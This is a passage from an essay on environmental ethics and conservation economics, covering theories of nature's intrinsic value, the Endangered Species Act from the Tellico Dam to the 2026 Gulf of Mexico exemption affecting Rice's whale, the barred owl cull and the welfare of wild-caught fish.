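Equally, nature could have intrinsic value without the act being wrong. If an elm matters only slightly, a freezing man may burn it.

Another difficulty is explaining how anything can be valuable when nobody is left to value it. Mannison thought that nothing could have value in a world without valuers. Elliot answered that valuers need not exist at the same time as the things they value. People alive today can value a forest that will outlast them, and on his account this is enough to make it valuable after they have gone. The Routleys appealed instead to possible people who would value the forest if they existed, an argument that Mathews says critics found strained.

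Routley and Routley, in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism* (1979), set out what they took to be the main argument for human chauvinism: values depend on what valuers prefer, what valuers prefer depends on their interests, and all valuers are human, so all values come down to human interests. The premise that preferences depend on interests looks weakest. When a woman leaves her money to protect a forest she will never visit, her preference need not serve any interest of hers. Even if every value needs a human valuer, people can value things other than human welfare.

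The Routleys also challenged the exclusion of non-humans without relying on the last man example. They argued that a trait could justify this exclusion only if all normal humans had it, including infants, and nothing else did. The trait would also have to explain why anything without it may be treated as a mere instrument. They asked, for instance, why reasoning should matter more than the ability to mix concrete. They considered about thirty traits, including language, tool use and the ability to laugh at oneself, and found none that met all the conditions.

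An anthropocentrist can reply that people owe a special loyalty to their own kind, but loyalty would justify giving other animals less weight, not none. This seems a better argument against anthropocentrism than the last man example, though it may support only sentientism, the view that every creature able to feel counts morally. The Routleys conceded that sentientism avoids many of the charges of arbitrariness, so plants, species and ecosystems need a separate argument.

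### Paul Taylor on living things

Paul Taylor gave the best-known argument for biocentrism in *Respect for Nature* (1986). Every organism grows, maintains itself and reproduces in its own way, so things can go well or badly for it. Taylor recognised that this alone does not show that how things go for an organism matters morally. He added that humans are one species among many, that all species depend on one another, and that people who rank humans highest usually do so only by judging other species by human standards. He argued that anyone who accepts this picture will respect every organism as having a worth of its own.

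The main objection is that nothing matters to a plant. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1974 that only something with interests can have moral standing, and it is unclear what interests an oak could have if it feels nothing. Taylor replied that a thing can be good for an organism whether or not the organism cares about it. Drought harms an oak, just as smoking harms someone who is happy to smoke. This shows that oaks can be harmed, but a sentientist will still ask why such harm should count when no experience gets worse.

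Taylor's view can also seem impossibly demanding, since people kill organisms whenever they eat or take an antibiotic. He allowed killing in self-defence and proposed rules for sharing the Earth fairly when the basic needs of humans and other organisms conflict. The last man breaks those rules because he kills without need. But Taylor's respect is for individual organisms, so felling the last elm would be no worse in itself than felling any other.

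### Callicott on ecosystems

Aldo Leopold's "land ethic" set a standard of integrity, stability and beauty, but he offered no systematic theory to support it. Callicott supplied one, drawing on David Hume and Charles Darwin. He argued that morality grew out of feelings such as sympathy and loyalty, which helped human groups hold together. As people came to see themselves as members of larger groups, they extended those feelings from the family to the tribe and the nation. Ecology shows that they also belong to a community of soils, waters, plants and animals, so the same feelings should extend to it. In a passage quoted in *Why Prometheus Suffers*, Callicott describes ecocentrists as wanting "a shift in the locus of intrinsic value from individuals" to the ecosystem as a whole.

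Critics feared that if the good of the community decides what is right, people might have to cull one another as they cull deer. The animal-rights philosopher Tom Regan called the idea "environmental fascism". Callicott replied that the land ethic adds to older duties without replacing them. Duties to family and fellow humans normally come first, but a grave threat to an ecosystem can outweigh a minor human interest.

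The reply removes the worst implication but makes the land ethic much less radical. The last man would still be guilty because he destroys the whole community for no serious purpose, but the last people might not be if they were meeting serious needs. Callicott's theory also bases nature's value on human feelings, so it needs something like Elliot's argument to explain why a forest would still matter once those feelings were gone.

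### Rolston on species

In arguing for the protection of species, Holmes Rolston imagined collectors who own specimens of a rare butterfly and would gain if somebody wiped out the rest of the species. He thought that wiping it out would be plainly wrong. *Duties to Endangered Species* contrasts the view that people have duties only to other people, so that the case for saving a species depends on its usefulness, with one that also recognises whatever value species have in themselves. Rolston held that a species is usually worth more than any of its members. In his view, extinction removes genetic possibilities, and anyone who deliberately destroys a species shows disrespect for the process that produces individual organisms.

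By Feinberg's test, a species is an even less likely candidate than an oak, because it is not an organism and has no experiences. Elliot asked whether saving a species has any value beyond the effects on its individual members. Rolston answered that a species is a living line that maintains its form over many generations, and that extinction, which he called a kind of superkilling, ends that line permanently. Lawrence Johnson argued similarly in *A Morally Deep World* (1991) that a species can flourish or decline, so things can go better or worse for it.

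Evolution has eliminated most of the species that ever lived, and from this the Australian philosopher William Grey concluded that ethics does not apply to nature on that timescale. Rolston distinguished natural extinctions, after which new species usually evolve, from those that people cause by destroying habitats faster than the losses can be replaced. His distinction is a good reason to worry about mass extinction, but a weaker reason to save a single beetle species, whose loss would hardly affect evolution.

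### Can anyone maximise these values?

A broader welfare function needs quantities that a planner can add up. Moore's early view supplies them in principle, because he thought intrinsic value comes in degrees. Taylor's view does not, because he set out duties, such as not harming organisms and making amends for harm already done. Adding up organisms would also give absurd results. There are very roughly 10^30 bacteria on Earth, and if each counted for a billionth of a billionth of a person, they would still outweigh humanity by more than a hundred to one.

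Leopold's standard is more like a goal, but it combines integrity, stability and beauty, which can conflict. Putting out every natural fire might make a forest more stable for a time while damaging species that depend on fire. Someone would have to decide how much integrity to give up for stability, and how to measure beauty. Callicott's later version is even harder to express as a sum, because it ranks duties by how close the community is and how much is at stake.

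A planner who maximised the number of species would let ten old ones die out in exchange for fifty new ones made in a laboratory. Rolston could not accept this trade, because he valued the natural history that produced the old species. Johnson thought that no strict rules could rank the interests of organisms, species and ecosystems, and that people should aim for respect and a tolerable way of living together.

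In 1980, the Routleys published their own replacement for the liberal principle. It allows people to do as they wish, provided that they do not interfere unwarrantedly with other beings that have preferences, and do not damage or devalue anything of value. Kaarlaakso reads the first condition as also covering trees and other plants, in a broad sense of "preference". The Routleys also reversed the burden of proof, so that someone who wants to clear a forest must first show that it is permissible.

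A planner could adopt such a limit and still maximise human welfare within it, much as economists who recognise critical natural capital want governments to keep certain stocks above a minimum. Under this limit, the last man acts wrongly, and no one has to decide how many units of human welfare a forest is worth. The limit is less useful for judging the last people, who kill the fish for a reason, because the Routleys left open how good a reason has to be.

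## The snail darter and Rice's whale: should species be weighed at all?

In 1973, the year of Routley's paper, the United States Congress wrote a limit of this kind into law. Section 7 of the Endangered Species Act requires every federal agency to ensure that nothing it does, funds or permits is likely to jeopardise the survival of a listed species. Another section forbids anyone to "take" a listed animal, which includes harming, capturing or killing it. At first, section 7 made no exception for projects that people badly wanted. The Supreme Court enforced it against a dam in 1978. In 2026 a committee of senior officials exempted the oil and gas industry in the Gulf of Mexico from it.

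### The Tellico Dam

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, began work on the Tellico Dam in 1967. The dam had no generators of its own, and TVA expected much of the benefit to come from boating and from developing land around the new lake. In 1973 the zoologist David Etnier found an unfamiliar fish, about three inches long, in the stretch of the Little Tennessee River that the lake would cover. He called it the snail darter because it ate snails. It needed clean, flowing water, and at the time nobody knew of any living elsewhere.

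Opponents of the dam sued, and in June 1978 the Supreme Court ruled in their favour by six votes to three in *TVA v. Hill*. The dam was nearly finished, and Congress had spent more than $100 million on it. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had meant to stop extinctions "whatever the cost". He added that Congress regarded the value of endangered species as "incalculable", and that judges had no power to weigh it against the money. Justice Lewis Powell, who dissented, thought the result absurd and predicted that Congress would change the law.

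Congress did so within five months. It created the Endangered Species Committee, soon nicknamed the God Squad because it can allow a species to die out. The committee has six permanent members, all senior officials, including the secretaries of the interior and agriculture and the president's chief economist. Under the ordinary procedure, it may exempt a project only if it finds that there is no reasonable alternative, the project is of regional or national importance, and its benefits clearly outweigh those of any course that would conserve the species. An exemption needs at least five votes, so the committee weighs the species against the project under rules that favour the species.

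In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt the Tellico Dam. Charles Schultze, the economist among its members, said the project was 95% complete and still not worth finishing. He based this on the remaining cost, including the value of the farmland the lake would flood, and disregarded the $100 million already spent because TVA could not recover it either way. Staff economists put the net loss from finishing the dam at roughly $700,000 a year. At the same meeting the committee allowed a dam in Wyoming to go ahead, on condition that its owners protected the whooping cranes downstream.

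That summer John Duncan, a congressman from Tennessee, amended a large spending bill to require TVA to finish the dam regardless of any other law. President Carter signed the bill in September, and TVA closed the dam's gates in November. The lake covered farms and the sites of several Cherokee towns. If the committee's economists were right, Congress had made people worse off and also endangered the fish.

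### One species or two?

The snail darter survived because biologists had moved some of the fish to another river before the valley flooded. They later found more in other parts of the Tennessee basin, and in 2022 the Fish and Wildlife Service declared the fish recovered and removed it from the list of threatened and endangered species. The lawsuit may still have been necessary, since people might never have moved or looked for a fish that the law did not protect.

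In 2025 a team including Ava Ghezelayagh and Thomas Near reported in *Current Biology* that the snail darter was not a separate species. They compared its genes and anatomy with those of its relatives and concluded that it was an eastern population of the stargazing darter, which also lives in Arkansas and Missouri. Zygmunt Plater, the lawyer who argued for the fish in the Supreme Court, disputes this.

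The finding might not have changed the ruling, because the Act can also protect a distinct population of a species. It matters more to an ecocentrist who objects specifically to extinction. If Near's team is right, the dam threatened one population of a fish that would have survived elsewhere. Biologists made the opposite change with Rice's whale, which they had classed with Bryde's whale and recognised as a separate species only in 2021. A rule against extinction therefore depends on distinctions that biologists may revise decades later. A planner who gives species a weight can adjust it a little in response to new evidence, although somebody still has to set it.

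### Weights and limits

In the broader welfare function, species have a term of their own, and a planner may give them up for a large enough gain elsewhere. The planner can instead leave species out of the sum and treat their survival as a condition:

maximise W, provided that Nⱼ ≥ Mⱼ for every species j

W is human welfare, Nⱼ is the population of species j, and Mⱼ is the smallest population that is likely to survive.

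Suppose a dam is worth $50 million to people and would wipe out a fish species that the planner values at $40 million. A planner who weighs the two will build the dam, while one who accepts a limit against extinction will refuse. Now suppose the dam would only reduce the fish from 10,000 to 5,000, and the species needs 2,000 to survive. The limit no longer rules out the dam, but a planner who also gives weight to each fish would still count the loss of 5,000 fish. Limits are stricter than weights about extinction but more lenient about smaller losses, so a planner who relied on a limit alone could reduce every wild species to the minimum it needs to survive.

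### The safe minimum standard

The economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed the safe minimum standard, a compromise between weights and limits. Its practical rule is to avoid extinction unless the cost of doing so is unacceptably large. Bishop (1977), in *The Economics of Endangered Species*, developed the idea and applied it to the California condor.

Ciriacy-Wantrup began with game theory. When nobody knows how likely each outcome is, one possible rule is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. If saving a species costs $10 million and losing it might cost $300 million, the planner should save it under this rule. Bishop objected that the rule, followed strictly, would require society to spend $299,999,999 to avoid a loss that might reach $300 million but might be nothing. He also objected that the planner would need to know the worst possible loss, which nobody knows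 for a species.

In 1991 Bishop and Richard Ready showed that the rule does not always favour conservation even when the planner knows the losses. In this version of their argument, a disease costs society $300 million, and saving a beetle that may provide a cure costs $10 million:

| | Worst loss if the beetle is saved | Worst loss if it dies out |
|---|---|---|
| The disease may strike, and the beetle would certainly cure it | $10m | $300m |
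| The disease has struck, and the beetle may or may not cure it | $310m | $300m |

When the disease has already struck, the worst outcome is that no cure exists and the money spent on the beetle is lost as well. The rule therefore lets the beetle die out, even though it might have provided a cure. Game theory is a weak foundation for the standard.

Bishop's comparison with insurance is more convincing. Most people insure their houses without working out the probability of a fire, but they wouldn't if the premium were too high. In the 1970s about 50 condors remained, and their main nesting area was also promising for oil. Bishop estimated that protecting them cost no more than $3 million a year, mostly in forgone oil production. This was about 1% of what Americans spent on chewing gum. He did not try to calculate what the condor was worth. He thought an economist should report the cost and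 put it in perspective, and the public should decide whether it is too much.

The condors declined further, and in 1987 biologists caught the last wild ones for breeding. There are now more than 500, many of them back in the wild.

One objection is that the cost may be small for one species but not for all of them. Bishop replied that the condor was unusually expensive because it happened to nest above oil. Bittel (2026), in *Extinction Is Forever, Intentional or Not*, counts about 1,700 species listed since 1973. If each cost as much as the condor, the total would be $5.1 billion a year in 1970s prices. The true figure would be far lower if Bishop was right, but a planner should consider the total cost as well as the cost of each species.

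The standard is also vague. If voters would pay $3 million a year for a bird but not $3 billion, they seem to have valued it after all, at somewhere between the two. But the standard differs from ordinary weighing because, like the Routleys' principle, it puts the burden of proof on anyone who would let the bird die out.

### Does a limit imply infinite value?

Someone who would refuse any price for a species may seem to value it infinitely, and sums that include infinite values give absurd results. Losing two species would be no worse than losing one, and even a tiny chance of saving a beetle species would justify closing every hospital.

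The safe minimum standard avoids this objection because it has a ceiling on cost. The reply for an absolute limit is that refusing to do something is not the same as putting a value on the result. A surgeon can refuse to kill one patient to provide organs for five others without believing that his life is infinitely valuable. If she did believe that, she would also have to spend the hospital's whole budget on giving him one more day. Similarly, section 7 forbids federal agencies to endanger species but does not require Congress to spend everything it has on rescuing them.

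This reply works for acts that are certain to cause an extinction, but most projects only make one more likely. A limit that forbade any risk would forbid almost everything, so the Act prohibits only what is "likely" to jeopardise a species. But small risks add up to a large one. If ten projects each carry an independent 5% chance of wiping out the same whale, the combined chance of extinction is 40%. Officials can account for this by reviewing the projects together, as they did in the Gulf.

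Limits also give no guidance when there isn't enough money to save every species. Suppose that saving one fish species costs $100 million and saving each of 100 beetle species costs $1 million. The limit requires saving all 101. If only $100 million is available, a planner who weighs species equally will save the beetles, but one who has only the limit has no basis for choosing.

### Human-centred reasons for a limit

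A planner who cares only about people can still want a limit on harm to species. Congress wrote in the Act that species have aesthetic, ecological, scientific and other value "to the Nation and its people". A 1973 congressional report, which the Supreme Court quoted, called them potential resources that might answer questions people had not yet learned to ask. So when the Court protected the snail darter "whatever the cost", it was enforcing a law that Congress had justified largely on human-centred grounds.

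Bishop's case for the safe minimum standard is also human-centred. Some American states once paid bounties for killing horseshoe crabs, which later proved useful for detecting bacterial toxins. By the 1970s scientists had tested only about 2% of flowering plants for alkaloids, the group of chemicals that includes morphine and quinine. Option value is one way to allow for such discoveries, but Bishop doubted that anyone could estimate it more than a decade or two ahead. He also thought the choice was partly about fairness, because the present generation gains from the oil or the dam while later generations risk losing something valuable.

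Another human-centred reason for a firm limit is that the people who do the weighing may be biased. In 1977 Congress's auditors criticised TVA's estimates of the benefits of the Tellico Dam. Suppose losing a fish would cost people $40 million, and a dam is worth $30 million but its builder claims $45 million. Officials who trust the builder will approve the dam, but a firm limit would stop it. The limit will also stop some dams that are worth more than the fish, so a human-centred planner should prefer it only if inflated claims are common or their results are very harmful. At Tellico the limit helped people in this way for a time, because it led to an independent review that found the dam wasteful.

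In practice the Act has rarely forced a choice between a project and a species. NRDC, an environmental group that has sued to defend the Act, says that section 7 reviews very rarely stop a project entirely and usually lead to changes that reduce the harm. According to Bittel, only 32 of the listed species have gone extinct. Some of the others would have survived without the Act, so the figure doesn't measure its success, but it doesn't suggest that the limit was useless either.

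A limit that exists for people's sake should be waived when keeping it would clearly leave them worse off than losing the species plausibly could. A human-centred planner therefore has reason to want an exemption committee. An ecocentrist might also accept one, but would want it to grant exemptions less often.

### Rice's whale and the Gulf exemption

Rice's whale lives only in the Gulf of Mexico. Government biologists think about 50 remain, according to OPB's *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling* (2026). The estimate is based on few sightings, and its 95% range is roughly 20 to 130. AM 920 The Answer's *Trump officials exempt oil and gas drilling in the Gulf* reports that their number fell by 22% after the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill. Ships serving the oil industry can also hit them.

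In May 2025 the National Marine Fisheries Service concluded in a review, known as a biological opinion, that all federally regulated oil and gas activity in the Gulf, taken together, was likely to jeopardise Rice's whale. On 31 March 2026 the committee voted unanimously to exempt all of that activity. It had last met in 1992, over logging in spotted owl forests.

The committee exempted Gulf drilling under section 7(j), which nobody had invoked before. Under that section, it "shall grant an exemption" if the secretary of defence finds one necessary for national security. The Endangered Species Committee (2026) concluded in its order that the usual application and standards did not apply. Members said they had no discretion to vote any other way, according to E&E News' *Trump Cabinet exempts Gulf drilling from species protections*. They therefore never compared the benefits of drilling with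 the loss of the whale. Section 7(j) makes national security a separate limit that overrides the one protecting species.

The exemption lasts as long as the drilling does. It frees agencies from their section 7 duties and allows the industry, under this Act, to harm any listed species during the exempted work. That includes sea turtles, manatees and sperm whales as well as Rice's whale.

### The government's case and its critics

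Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, set out the government's reasons in a formal finding (Department of War, 2026). The Gulf produces about 2 million barrels of oil a day, 15% of American output. Hegseth argues that lawsuits could lead a court to strike down the biological opinion on which all this production depends. Officials could then no longer approve new work, and companies that kept going would risk prosecution. A court did strike down the previous opinion in 2024, but it delayed the effect of its ruling and drilling continued. In January 2026 another court faulted the new opinion for protecting the whale too much, so the legal uncertainty came from both sides.

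According to the finding, losing the Gulf's oil would raise American petrol prices by 16% to 21% in 2027 and jet fuel prices by 28% to 37%, and poorer households would suffer most. Seven refineries in the region supply fuel for 85 military bases, and higher oil prices would benefit Russia and Iran. Hegseth also pointed to the war with Iran, which had disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. He argued that he could act without waiting for a court to stop production, and that lawsuits were already discouraging investment.

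Critics doubt that the Act threatened production. Earthjustice's *Gulf Environmental Groups Sue Trump Administration* says that the government had denied no oil or gas permits because of it, and that drillers had recently told a court the protections were not disrupting their work. *Trump officials cite ESA threats to Gulf oil, but production is soaring*, an article on Representative Huffman's website, notes that Gulf output in 2025 was the highest since at least 1998. Environmental groups say they wanted greater precautions for the whale and never sought a shutdown, according to E&E News' *Trump officials focus on litigation in endangered species exemption*.

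The safe minimum standard helps to separate the cost of precautions from the cost of giving up the Gulf's oil, which the argument tends to confuse. At an illustrative $70 a barrel, that oil sells for about $51 billion a year, or roughly $1 billion for each surviving whale. Most people would probably call that cost unacceptably large if saving the species really required it. But the relevant cost is that of the precautions, such as measures to stop ships hitting whales. Some operators found them onerous, but Hegseth's finding includes no estimate of their cost. The risk of a shutdown also counts, though only in proportion to its probability. A 1% chance each year of losing a full year's production would mean an expected loss of about $510 million in sales.

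Even that overstates the loss, because oil left in the ground can still be sold later. Bishop made this point about the condor's oil, arguing that the true cost was the cost of delay. An extinct whale species cannot be recovered. The government's partial answer is that a sudden halt could permanently damage neglected wells and pipelines. This is a good reason to avoid an abrupt shutdown, but the court had already avoided one in its 2024 ruling by giving officials time to write a new opinion. On the published evidence, the government has shown that losing the Gulf's oil would be very costly, but not that protecting the whale would be.

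The government also says the exemption will not materially increase the risk to wildlife, because the order requires existing precautions to continue. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf* questions whether anyone could enforce those precautions under the Act, now that the industry is exempt from it. Patrick Parenteau, a law professor quoted by OPB, warned that Trump could become the first person to knowingly wipe out a species. His warning may be too pessimistic if companies keep to the precautions.

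The whale still has the protection of the Marine Mammal Protection Act, which has no similar exemption committee. Under that law, government scientists estimate how many animals people could kill each year without preventing a population from recovering:

allowance = minimum population × ½ × maximum growth rate × recovery factor

For Rice's whale, the minimum population is 34, the assumed maximum growth rate is 4% and the recovery factor for such an endangered animal is 0.1. The allowance is therefore 0.068 whales a year, or about one death every 15 years, and a single collision could cause that death.

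### Courts and Congress

In June 2026 a federal judge in Maryland dismissed a lawsuit by environmental groups against the 2025 biological opinion. The government had argued that the exemption stripped the opinion of legal force and left the court nothing to decide. Noe, Petersen and colleagues (2026) report in *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge to Key ESA Decision* that the judge found the case moot but had not yet published her reasons.

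Other suits challenge the exemption itself. The challengers argue that the committee skipped required steps and that the security finding was arbitrary. The government replies that only a federal appeals court may hear such a challenge. On 23 November a court accepted this argument and dismissed a coalition's suit without deciding whether the exemption was lawful, according to *Judge Dismisses Gulf Wildlife Exemption Suit, Citing Appeals-Court Jurisdiction* (2026). A separate case was still open in late October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Center For Biological Diversity v. Burgum*, and NRDC lists its own as active. Both face the same objection. The Act allows only 90 days to petition an appeals court, so groups that filed only in the lower court may now need a judge to transfer their cases.

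Congress could also reverse the exemption. Oceana's *Lawmakers Introduce Bill to Restore Endangered Species Protections in Gulf of Mexico* (2026) describes the Protect Gulf Life Act, which Representative Don Beyer introduced in May. The bill would cancel the exemption and bar the committee from reconsidering the question for three years. Another bill, H.R. 1897, would expand the legal grounds for exemptions, according to NRDC's *Congress Set to Vote on Gutting Endangered Species Protections*.

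The Trump administration has narrowed the Act's other main limit, the ban on taking listed animals. Grist's *Trump is gutting the Endangered Species Act* (2026) reports that since September 2026 the administration has no longer treated destroying a listed species' habitat as harm to the species. Under that reading, a private landowner may bulldoze the forest where the last members of a species live, although shooting them is still illegal.

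## Owls and fish: when animal welfare and conservation conflict

Saving one species sometimes means killing members of another. In August 2024 the United States Fish and Wildlife Service approved a plan to shoot up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years in Washington, Oregon and California. The plan is meant to save the northern spotted owl, whose forests were at issue when the God Squad met in 1992. People who agree that human welfare is too narrow an objective still disagree about this plan, because some care about individual owls and others about the survival of species.

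### The barred owl cull

Barred owls are native to eastern North America and spread west during the twentieth century, probably helped by settlers who planted trees on the Great Plains and put out fires. They are larger and more aggressive than spotted owls, eat a wider range of prey and need less space, so they push spotted owls out even in unlogged old forest.

Biologists tested removal in five areas across the three states. They shot 2,485 barred owls and compared these areas with nearby forest where they had shot none. A team led by David Wiens of the US Geological Survey reported in 2021 that spotted owls declined by 0.2% a year where barred owls had been removed and by 12.1% a year elsewhere. At those rates, 1,000 spotted owls would become 980 after ten years with a cull and 275 without one. This is strong evidence that shooting barred owls can stop the decline, but not yet evidence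 of a recovery. Barred owls also move back in when the shooting stops.

Opponents put the cost at $1.35 billion by applying the rate from one grant, about $3,000 an owl, to all 450,000 owls. A 2024 research estimate was lower, at $4.5 million to $12 million a year at first, which would come to at most $360 million over 30 years.

The plan allows agencies, tribes and landowners to kill barred owls but doesn't require anyone to do so. Animal welfare groups sued to stop it in 2024. In October 2025 the Senate voted 72 to 25 against a resolution to cancel it, which left the plan in force going into 2026. Some timber companies had lobbied to keep the plan because they feared cancelling it would delay logging on federal land.

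### What each objective recommends

A human-centred planner has to find out how much people want spotted owls to survive and how much they mind the shooting. The money matters less, since $12 million a year is about 9 cents for each American household. The planner should approve the cull if most people would gladly pay that and are not too upset by the killing, but accept the loss of the spotted owl if enough people find the killing repugnant. The right decision could therefore change with public opinion even if nothing changed for either species of owl.

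A sentientist planner gives a barred owl's life the same weight as a spotted owl's. If each barred owl shot would have lived another five years, and the cull keeps an extra 5,000 spotted owls alive throughout the 30 years (both figures are invented), the cull loses 2.25 million years of owl life and gains 150,000. The true loss is smaller, because a young barred owl with no territory can take over a dead one's and live longer as a result. But these replacements would have to make up about 93% of the loss before the cull produced a net gain in years of owl life. A sentientist will probably oppose the cull, but can't be certain without knowing how it would affect the mice and squirrels that owls eat, since fewer owls might mean better lives for them.

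An ecocentrist has the strongest reason to support the plan. It would kill less than half a percent of North America's barred owls each year, which would not endanger that species, while the northern spotted owl may disappear. An ecocentrist might still hesitate. If barred owls had spread west entirely by themselves, the spotted owl's decline would look more like the natural extinctions that Rolston distinguished from those that people cause. The northern spotted owl is also a subspecies, and its relatives in California and the south-west would outlive it, though barred owls threaten the Californian birds too.

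Similar conflicts arise when conservationists remove introduced animals. Treich cites Great Bird Island, off Antigua, where conservationists eradicated rats to protect a snake described as the rarest in the world. The snake's population has since grown twentyfold across four islands. In Italy, by contrast, animal welfare groups went to court to stop officials from eradicating a non-native squirrel, and the delay let the squirrels become too well established to remove.

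A sentientist cares how animals are killed as well as how many. Yellow phosphorus, a poison used on feral pigs, takes several days to kill them. If shooting and poisoning the pigs saved the same native plants, a planner who counted only species would have no reason to prefer shooting, but one who cared about the pigs might accept shooting and reject poison.

### Callicott and Sagoff on the split

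Callicott set out this conflict in 1980, long before the cull. In *Animal Liberation*, he argued that concern for animals and concern for nature, which many people then assumed were the same cause, rest on incompatible principles. Supporters of animal liberation such as Peter Singer followed Jeremy Bentham in treating pain as the basic evil, wherever it occurs, while Leopold's land ethic puts the biotic community first. Callicott wrote that killing a white-tailed deer "might actually be a moral requirement" where deer are so numerous that they damage their surroundings. He would also remove beavers and their dams from a clear stream for the sake of its fish, insects and herons, although beavers are probably more intelligent than any of them.

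Callicott compared an ecosystem to a body to explain how a whole can matter more than its parts. Exercise strains some tissues and wears out cells faster, but it is good for the person. He most needs the comparison to justify harming individual animals for the sake of the ecosystem, but it is weakest there because a deer, unlike a cell, may suffer badly when it dies.

Sagoff (1984), in *Animal Liberation and Environmental Ethics*, argued against animal liberation by asking what concern for suffering would require in the wild. If people must relieve animals' suffering whatever its cause, as he took Singer to believe, they should start in nature, where suffering is greatest and most animals die young from hunger, cold, disease or predators. Sagoff suggested they could leave out surplus grain laced with contraceptives, heat animals' dens, and convert national parks into farms, where an animal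 would at least have a good chance of surviving its first year. He expected environmentalists to find this absurd, but thought a consistent follower of Singer would have to take it seriously. He therefore concluded that "Environmentalists cannot be animal liberationists."

A sentientist can reply that heating dens and feeding deer would probably do more harm than good, since nobody can predict the effects on the rest of the ecosystem. This is a sensible reason to leave wild animals alone for now, but it holds only while we can't predict those effects, and Sagoff's claim was about what sentientists must accept in principle. Some have since accepted it. Treich cites a 2020 proposal to use gene editing to make some wild species less fertile or less able to suffer, or even to change what predators eat.

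Another response is to deny that people owe every animal the same things. On the relational view associated with Clare Palmer, people must look after animals they have domesticated or captured but should mostly leave wild ones alone. They would therefore have no general duty to provide wild animals with heated dens. The view would also seem to rule out shooting barred owls, unless people have a duty to repair the damage because they helped the birds spread.

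### Attempts at reconciliation

Jamieson (1998), in *Animal Liberation is an Environmental Ethic*, thought the conflict between environmentalists and animal liberationists was exaggerated. They oppose many of the same people, including those who clear rainforest for cattle, and many belong to organisations of both kinds. He proposed that creatures whose lives can go better or worse from their own point of view have primary value, while species, forests and rivers have derivative value, which depends on how they fit into those creatures' lives. People can still value such things for their own sake, as they do a masterpiece, even though a masterpiece would not matter if nobody had ever been able to see or know of it. Jamieson thought derivative value could be very great, and that something with it could sometimes outweigh a sentient being.

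Jamieson's view lets a sentientist care deeply about the spotted owl as a species, but it doesn't settle whether saving the species is worth killing 450,000 barred owls, because he gave no method for comparing the two kinds of value. It also leaves the ecosystem term in the broader welfare function at zero, which an ecocentrist would regard as giving up the main point.

Callicott had also changed his position, and by the late 1980s he was arguing that one theory could cover both causes. In 1995 he wrote that the land ethic favours a vegetarian diet. In a reply to Jamieson, he said he now rejected many conclusions of his 1980 article, which he had written to distinguish the two kinds of concern as sharply as possible.

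The two sides agree most clearly on meat. According to Treich, farm animals take up about 80% of the world's agricultural land, much of it former wild habitat, and people kill about 80 billion land animals a year for food, many of them after miserable lives. In rich countries, eating less meat would help wild species and farm animals, and probably people's health too.

Treich would protect ecosystems only so far as this raises the combined welfare of humans and sentient animals, and he holds that a loss of biodiversity has no moral significance in itself. He points out that it makes no difference to an individual animal whether its species is close to extinction, so rescuers should treat a common bird covered in oil as readily as a rare one. On this view, the spotted owl's rarity adds nothing to the case for the cull. The position is consistent, but anyone who thinks the death of a species'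 last member is a loss beyond that one animal's life will have to reject it.

### How many fish people catch

Fisheries officials measure catches in tonnes, which makes sense if fish matter only as food or as a stock. A sentientist also needs to know how many fish are in a tonne. Mood and Brooke (2024), in *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually*, divided the official tonnage for each species by an estimate of what one fish weighs when caught. They concluded that people caught between 1.1 and 2.2 trillion wild fish a year, on average, from 2000 to 2019. These catches weighed about 77 million tonnes a year, so the average fish weighed 35 to 70 grams.

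The range is wide because nobody records the weight of individual fish worldwide, so Mood and Brooke had to collect figures through internet searches. Both work for organisations that campaign on animal welfare, but others can check their method, and it probably produces an underestimate because it leaves out illegal catches, fish that crews throw back, and fish that die in lost nets.

Peruvian anchoveta alone make up 28% of the total. More than half of the fish caught in 2010 became fishmeal and oil, much of which goes to feed farmed fish and other livestock. In 2019 about seven in eight vertebrates killed for food or feed were wild-caught fish. Crews stun very few of them, so most suffocate, are crushed, or die during gutting.

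### Do fish feel pain?

These numbers matter to a sentientist only if fish can suffer. *Fish welfare in a changing world*, a review by 17 specialists (Rey Planellas, Saraiva and colleagues, 2026), reports that some species have nerve endings that respond to heat, pressure and harmful chemicals much as those of mammals do. When experimenters inject acid under a fish's skin, the fish breathes faster and stops eating. Painkillers such as morphine reduce these reactions, and larger doses reduce them more.

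A reflex might explain some of this, since an animal can pull away from damage without feeling anything. Other experiments are harder to explain as reflexes. Fish learn to fear a light or sound that comes before an electric shock, and their response to harm depends on how hungry they are and whether other fish are nearby. They seem to weigh the harm against other things they want.

Sceptics object that fish have no cerebral cortex, which they consider necessary for conscious pain. Rey Planellas and colleagues answer that fish have a pallium, the structure from which the mammalian cortex developed, and that it performs some of the same functions. They admit that few of the experiments have been repeated in other species or settings. Results from a few species are limited evidence about all fish, but they make it hard to justify giving fish no weight at all.

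### When a healthier stock means more deaths

Ending overfishing is good for a species and, in most cases, for people. It may not reduce the number of fish that people kill. The cod illustration from Newfoundland shows why, if each cod weighs 2 kilograms when caught:

| | Stock (tonnes) | Yearly catch (tonnes) | Cod caught each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | 0.6 million | 192,000 | 96 million |
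| Maximum sustainable yield | 1.5 million | 300,000 | 150 million |
| Single owner, no discounting | 1.8 million | 288,000 | 144 million |
| A stock kept higher still | 2.4 million | 192,000 | 96 million |
| No fishing | 3 million | 0 | 0 |

Moving from open access to a single owner triples the stock, which an ecocentrist would welcome. Catches fall while the stock rebuilds, but then stay permanently higher than under open access, killing 48 million more cod every year. To catch fewer cod than the open-access fleet, a planner would have to keep the stock above 2.4 million tonnes, far more than any fishing company would want.

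Fishery economists count the larger catch from rebuilt stocks as a benefit. *Benefits of Rebuilding Global Marine Fisheries Outweigh Costs*, a 2012 study, measures the global loss from overfishing as the gap between the catches of overfished species and their maximum sustainable yield. A sentientist might count that additional catch as a harm.

Larger fish could reverse the result. When fleets fish less hard, more fish live long enough to grow large. If the average cod in the single owner's catch weighed 3 kilograms instead of 2, the owner would kill 96 million a year, as many as the open-access fleet, and at 4 kilograms only 72 million. Fishcount, the campaign for which Mood works, therefore recommends sustainable fishing and wants fleets to aim for fewer, larger fish. Whether a particular policy achieves this depends on the species and the nets, so managers would have to count fish as well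 as weigh them.

### Why the effect on fish welfare is uncertain

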